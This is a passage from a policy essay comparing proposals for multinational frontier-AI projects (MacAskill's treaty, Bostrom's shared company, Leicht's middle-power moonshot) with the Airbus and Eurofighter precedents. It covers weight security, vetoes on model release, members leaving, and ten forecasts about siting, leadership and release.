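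The second safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them, so a government that seized a data centre could not use the files it got.

Dividing the weights works best while the model is in storage. To run the model, a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights, and half of the project's computing would be in the United States. The Blueprint warns that whoever hosts the chips may be able to tamper with them, though better hardware security could reduce the risk. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only if it is technically feasible.

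Placing the other half of the computing hardware in allied countries is a simpler safeguard, because those governments could keep it if the United States broke the agreement. Under any of these measures, the allies could stop the project but not choose what it builds, much as Germany could block a Eurofighter export but not arrange one.

### Selling shares instead of signing a treaty

Bostrom would rather leave AGI to one or more companies and open them to investors worldwide. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The home government, most likely the American one, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them.

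Bostrom mainly argues that company law already exists and investors trust it, while a treaty organisation would be untested and slow to set up. Private investors could supply much of the money, and wealthy American shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure by their own government. Bostrom compared the company model with an earlier version of the Intelsat idea and conceded that a joint project of governments might seem more legitimate. Its members could also keep their profits out of reach of American tax, whereas taxes on a company go mainly to the country where it is based.

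Foreigners who bought shares might still have little control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with, for illustration, one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and would reserve some of the most powerful for "key parties". If 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 per cent would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but even then the American government could forbid a product or halt development by law. Germany, for example, helped to bring about the failure of the proposed merger between EADS and BAE without holding any shares.

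Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer than it looks. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. This is an argument against an American national project, but it does not show that control would be spread more widely among investors than among MacAskill's nine governments.

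### The price of a project without the United States

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. Allied countries lost access too, and apparently no one in Washington had considered them. In response, Leicht (2026) worked out in *The Moonshot* what it would cost the middle powers to build their own frontier model.

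Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would account for $275–300 billion of this. Staff would cost $65 billion, partly because the project would have to match American salaries without offering valuable shares. Another $80 billion would pay for measures such as cheaper electricity, to keep voters and industries from turning against the project. Leicht admits that the figures for chips could be far off.

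Leicht's design gives governments less control than the first two plans. About seven founders, chosen mainly for their research ability, would run the project like a private company. It would absorb existing firms such as Mistral with little regard for their current structures, while Tan and colleagues would build on them. Each government would appoint a "czar" to keep it informed and pass on its most important demands, but the czars would stay out of technical work. Countries outside the core group could pay for access but would not get full votes.

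Leicht thinks the main danger is that members will leave. The United States could offer one of them data centres or an exemption from export controls in return for quitting. Leicht therefore proposes that members commit most of their money and computing power in advance, with no way to take it back. Similar terms kept Germany in the Eurofighter project in 1992, though it still did not want the aircraft.

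Leicht expects only the European Union, Canada and Australia to join at first, because Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too heavily on American protection to be reliable members. Tan and colleagues include all three in their company. The project would also need American chips. To keep getting them, members would have to threaten to withhold equipment that American chip companies need, such as the Dutch firm ASML's machines. MacAskill would have them use the same leverage to get into an American project, and they could hardly use it for both purposes.

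Leicht sees little value in small versions of the project. He argues that if the United States keeps selling access, importing its models is cheaper, and if it stops, a model that is months behind will not protect anyone. The Blueprint counters that even a project that missed the frontier would leave its members with trained researchers, good data and useful infrastructure. Leicht's argument is more convincing for countries that want protection from an American cut-off than as an objection to the pilot in *Airbus for AI*, which costs so little that governments could try it before deciding on anything larger.

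Leicht doubts that any group of governments will spend the money, and would rather they build leverage and negotiate access to American models. Caffarra, in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), replies to a later version of this argument that closer ties with American labs would only deepen Europe's dependence on them. The shutdown of Fable 5 supports that worry, and Leicht shares it, writing in the essay that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful about cooperation, arguing that middle powers can together keep meaningful technological independence even though none can match the United States or China alone.

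### What has started by December 2026

Project Tapestry is the most advanced attempt to train a model across borders, although its members are mostly institutions rather than states. The AI Alliance, a non-profit group with more than 200 member organisations, held the first planning workshop for about 30 participants in Paris in May 2026 (AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*). In June the Indian company BharatGen agreed to lead India's part, and the AI Alliance published a supportive statement from the Indian government's principal scientific adviser.

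In AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting weights to the others, so the data never leaves the participant's country. A central team combines the weights into a base model, which every participant can adapt and own. It reports a first result on 1 September, when four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models this way.

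One problem was that the Indian site, which had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, finished processing its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. This is weak evidence because there were so few sites, but it suggests that a member with more computing power could shape a shared model more than the others, regardless of the voting rules. Combining the weights half as often also made the result about a third worse, so members that want a good model have to exchange updates often.

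The project plans to build a small model of its own by the end of 2026. It will attempt a frontier model no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it can find the money, data and computing power. The central team will have something like design authority over the base model, so who appoints that team will matter a good deal.

European governments have committed more money. In September 2026, 19 EU states launched a programme to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). In early December the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight large European companies had pledged to work together on AI projects (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

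On 2 December, seven European countries launched the venture closest to the three plans, the European Future AI Initiative, in Paris with the support of the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls it a public-private initiative. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will set up a joint laboratory that has more than €1 billion in initial funding and is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

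The laboratory will be non-profit and publish its research openly. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary, puts its computing at 100 million chip-hours a year. That is a thousand times as much as the pilot in *Airbus for AI*, but equals only about 11,400 chips running continuously. Leicht thought a frontier project needed three million chips.

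The seven countries' laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, rather than try to match the American labs in size. This fits the Blueprint's advice to look for advances that do not depend on scale. Six months earlier, Leicht had called such research a long shot because a company with far more computing power would probably find any breakthrough first.

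## Does the aircraft record carry over to AI?

Airbus is a popular precedent for allied AI projects because mid-sized countries used it to catch up with a much larger American industry. Whether the rest of the aircraft record also applies, including the vetoes and the rivalry over sites, depends on five premises:

1. The members are near-equal.
2. They can divide the work by country.
3. The project can survive delay.
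4. A member loses a lot by leaving.
5. Each member must consent before the others use or sell the product.

Different parts of the comparison between aircraft and AI depend on different premises. If partners cannot divide the work of training a model, for example, we can learn little about AI from the Eurofighter's workshare rules, but its export disputes may still be relevant.

### Whether the members would be near-equal

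France, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea could plausibly form a group of near-equals, but no group that includes the United States could. By the count of Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had 93 per cent of the G7's AI chips in October 2025, whereas no partner ever held more than half of Airbus. The gap in spending is similar. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, while the EU hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money for up to seven "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centres.

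A small member may still have a lot of leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American industry needs, and Spain can block a Eurofighter export with only 14 per cent of the work. This leverage could help allies negotiate their way into an American project. It would be weaker afterwards, because data centres that already have their chips would keep running if the allies withheld new equipment, whereas an aircraft cannot fly without its fuselage. The F-35, over which Britain expected little influence, is probably a better comparison for an American-led project.

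Near-equal partners might all depend on the United States even if it isn't a member. Japan's Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, is developing AI for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls.

### Dividing a training run

A firm in Britain could build wings for an aircraft assembled in Toulouse because the partners agreed in advance how the parts would fit together. An AI training run can't be divided into separately built parts in this way, because it repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Several countries can still share a run, as Project Tapestry has done on a small scale, but Abecassis and colleagues expect computing in one place to keep a slight performance advantage.

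Other work is easier to divide. The cost of running a finished model rises with the number of users in each country, so each member could serve its own users. Members could also split up the work of labelling data, testing the model and adapting it to particular industries. They would then compete mainly for the data centres, chips and staff needed for the central training run, much as the Airbus partners competed for final assembly. According to Brookings, EU states already compete over who will host the computing, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs.

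This rivalry might be milder than in aircraft if members accepted access to the model as their fair return. But a data centre also gives its host physical control, because the host could seize the machines or cut off their power. A government that distrusts its partners might want a site even if it created no jobs.

### How long an AI project can wait

The Typhoon was still useful when it reached the RAF more than four years late, but AI models become outdated much sooner. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that openly released models were more than six months behind the best closed ones, though only about three months behind in some abilities. British project managers attributed an average delay of 11 months to cooperation, which would put an AI project behind by nearly twice those six months. A year-long dispute that only delays an aircraft could therefore amount to deadlock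 in AI, because the model would no longer be worth having by the time the members agreed.

This is less of a problem for projects that aren't trying to build the most capable general model. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and similar systems, where buyers may care more about security and legal control than about price. Noetra plans a general model for around 2028 and one for robots around 2030. A project on that timetable could survive a year-long dispute, but Brookings warns that the longer customers use foreign systems, the harder they will find them to replace. The aircraft record is therefore a better guide to industrial AI than to competition over the most capable models.

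### Leaving with the product

If Germany had left the Eurofighter in 1992, it would have abandoned a half-developed aircraft that it could not easily have finished alone. A member of an AI project could leave with a copy of the model's weights, unless the project had secured them. Abecassis and colleagues add that leading AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so researchers who went home would take much of the valuable knowledge with them.

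A stolen or copied model loses value as better ones appear, and a country that left would still need chips and staff to train a successor. A member would lose the most by leaving during a training run, when it has paid but has no finished model. It would lose the least just after the run, when its copy is as good as anyone else's. In an aircraft programme, the loss from leaving mostly grows as the partners spend more, but in an AI project it could fall again each time a model is finished, giving members a new opportunity to threaten to leave.

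Rules can give members more to lose by leaving. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published with MacAskill's plan, members gain the right to buy the most advanced chips. A country that left and trained a very large model without permission would also lose all AI-related trade with the members. Brookings proposes the milder rule that members keep their access to subsidised computing and shared models only while they contribute. The treaty's penalties might keep an ally from leaving, but they would hardly deter the United States, whose companies design the chips.

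### Consent to use the model

Germany could block British exports because every Eurofighter needed German parts. Once an AI model is finished, however, a member with a complete copy and enough chips could run it without the other partners' help or consent. The others could veto its use only if the rules gave them that right and they could enforce it, perhaps by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the members.

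A government can also block use through its own laws, without a consortium vote. In June 2026, an American order barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that hosted an allied project could probably do something similar.

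Members' control also depends on how the models are released. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether to license their models, run them centrally or publish the weights. Members can cut off access to a central service, much as Germany could withhold spare parts from Saudi Arabia, but they cannot recall published weights that others may have copied. They would have to use a veto before publication.

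Abecassis and colleagues expect members with different interests to make it harder for a project to withhold its models. MacAskill expects shared control to help hold back dangerous models. Both could be right, depending on whether the default is to release or withhold a model when the members disagree.

### Whether deadlock could be a safeguard

Suppose three governments own a project and each can veto the release of a model. If their staff train a model that might help criminals break into computer networks, one worried government can keep it off the market while engineers work on the problem.

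Now suppose the model is already in use, and withdrawing it requires all three governments to agree. After several attacks, two want to withdraw it. The third refuses because its companies depend on the model, so the veto that prevented a risky release in the first case now keeps a risky model in use.

Some invented probabilities show how much the default could matter. Suppose each government, judging independently, has an 80 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a safe one.

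| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to proceed | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three decide | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to stop | 51.2% | 0.1% |

If all three governments must agree before a model can proceed, the rule stops almost every dangerous model, but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. If all three must agree to stop a model, nearly half of the dangerous ones get through. Under majority rule, it makes no difference whether the governments vote to proceed or to stop, because at least two of the three always agree. Real governments would share test results and intelligence, so their judgements would be less independent than in this calculation. If all three always reached the same view, every rule, with or without a veto, would stop 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of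 safe ones.

Both defaults applied to the Eurofighter. Germany could delay the sale of new aircraft to Saudi Arabia for years, but the Saudis kept flying the ones they already had.

MacAskill's draft treaty lists deploying a model and releasing its weights as major decisions, but not withdrawing a model or starting a larger training run, so the United States could apparently settle those last two alone. Enforcing the treaty is also on the list, which means the allies could not vote to enforce it against the United States. Bostrom's system of signed messages would serve the allies better, because the data centres would need their continuing consent to run.

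A veto on release also does little good if a rival is about to release something similar. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether merging Western efforts would increase their lead over China and so give them more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. A merged project would have more computing power, but it would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by speeding up. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to slow down.

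Deadlock can delay safety work as well as risky steps. If members argue for six months over where to put a data centre, they lose six months of any lead and may have less time for testing later. A member could also veto the budget for safety research.

The case for vetoes is stronger when the concern is that one government might seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if several governments controlled the first AGI project, the others could resist a member that became authoritarian. But they would need a way to make that member obey. The 2024 paper argues that rules within a single project would probably be a less reliable check than competition between projects, because a government can more easily abandon a policy than get rid of its competitors.

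### Ten predictions

The aircraft record should help predict some of what allied AI projects will do. The predictions below apply to projects in which at least three governments jointly pay to train a large general model. A project's "main model" is the most capable one it has trained so far. High confidence means a chance of about four in five, moderate about two in three, and low only slightly better than even.

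| Subject | Project | Prediction | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting | Middle-power | The two largest contributors each host a headquarters or core data centre | One of them hosts neither when the project finishes its first main model | High |
| Siting | US-led | More than half of the computing is in the United States | Allied sites have half or more after three years | High |
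| Workshare | Middle-power | Large contributors receive spending roughly in proportion to what they pay | One receives less than half its proportional share over three years without other compensation | Moderate |
| Workshare | US-led | An American company leads the training of the first main model | A company from another member leads it | High |
| Leadership | Middle-power | The first chair and chief executive come from different countries | Both come from the same country | High |
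| Leadership | US-led | The first head of the project is American | The first head comes from another member | Moderate |
| Release | Middle-power | At least one of the first three main models waits more than three months after testing for a government's consent | None of the three waits that long | Low |
| Release | US-led | The United States restricts allied access to a model without a vote of the members | It imposes no such restriction in the first three years | Low |
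| Exit | Middle-power | At least one state that joined the planning leaves before the first full-scale training run | All of them help pay for that run | Moderate |
| Exit | US-led | No ally leaves in the first three years | An ally withdraws | Moderate |

For a middle-power AI project, the aircraft evidence is strongest on how partners divide sites and senior posts. EADS had two headquarters and two chief executives, and GCAP's founders divided the first top posts and the engineering sites among themselves. The prediction about senior posts covers only the first appointments, because Airbus later had a French chairman and a French chief executive at the same time.

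A recent deal between two AI companies followed much the same pattern. In September 2026 Canada's Cohere agreed to combine with its German rival Aleph Alpha. Cohere plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and to keep a research centre in Heidelberg. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Aleph Alpha's leaders will become chief operating officer and chief research officer of the combined company. The companies call the deal a merger, but a source familiar with it described it as Cohere buying the smaller firm. If so, we can infer little about who owns the company from how its sites and posts are divided.

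The German government also plans to buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. According to Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, the stake carries far-reaching special rights, and the company has committed to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. The government is also considering a larger investment. Germany has secured promises of work for almost no money, which suggests that workshare may depend on political leverage as much as on funding. But this is one private company in two countries, and the deal came before the predictions, so it cannot test them.

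Workshare in a middle-power project is harder to predict than sites, because governments might accept access to the model in place of jobs. The A400M gives some reason to doubt this, because its buyers put a work-allocation clause into a supposedly commercial contract. For a US-led project, the predictions about siting and workshare depend more on American resources than on the aircraft record. MacAskill observes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and that supply would be easier to expand there. All three companies he names as possible contractors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have American connections. Who would lead the project is less certain, because the United States might give an ally that post to make its own majority more acceptable.

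The predictions about release are the least certain. Members of a middle-power project may avoid vetoes. Brookings recommends that a supermajority approve major spending so that no member can dominate or hold out, and members could adopt a similar rule for releasing models. The prediction for a US-led project relies mainly on the order of June 2026, which applied to a private company. A treaty might make Washington more careful, since its allies would have paid for the model.

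There is more aircraft evidence on partners leaving. Britain left Airbus, France left the Eurofighter talks, and Italy and Portugal left the A400M, all before full development began. The Franco-German fighter collapsed at a similar stage, while GCAP has kept its founders. Four of the five lost a partner or collapsed early, but five well-known programmes are a small and unrepresentative sample.

The United States might also put pressure on members of a middle-power AI project. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, but could not determine whether the department would send it. According to the draft, signing up was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Brookings thinks that wording is broad enough to cover an independent middle-power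 effort. Allies in a US-led project would instead have an incentive to stay, because they could lose access to advanced chips if they left.

The seven-country European laboratory due to start work in 2027 may be an early, partial test. Its founders will have to choose sites and leaders whether or not it trains a large general model. The laboratory plans to publish its research openly, so it is a poor test of the predictions about release.
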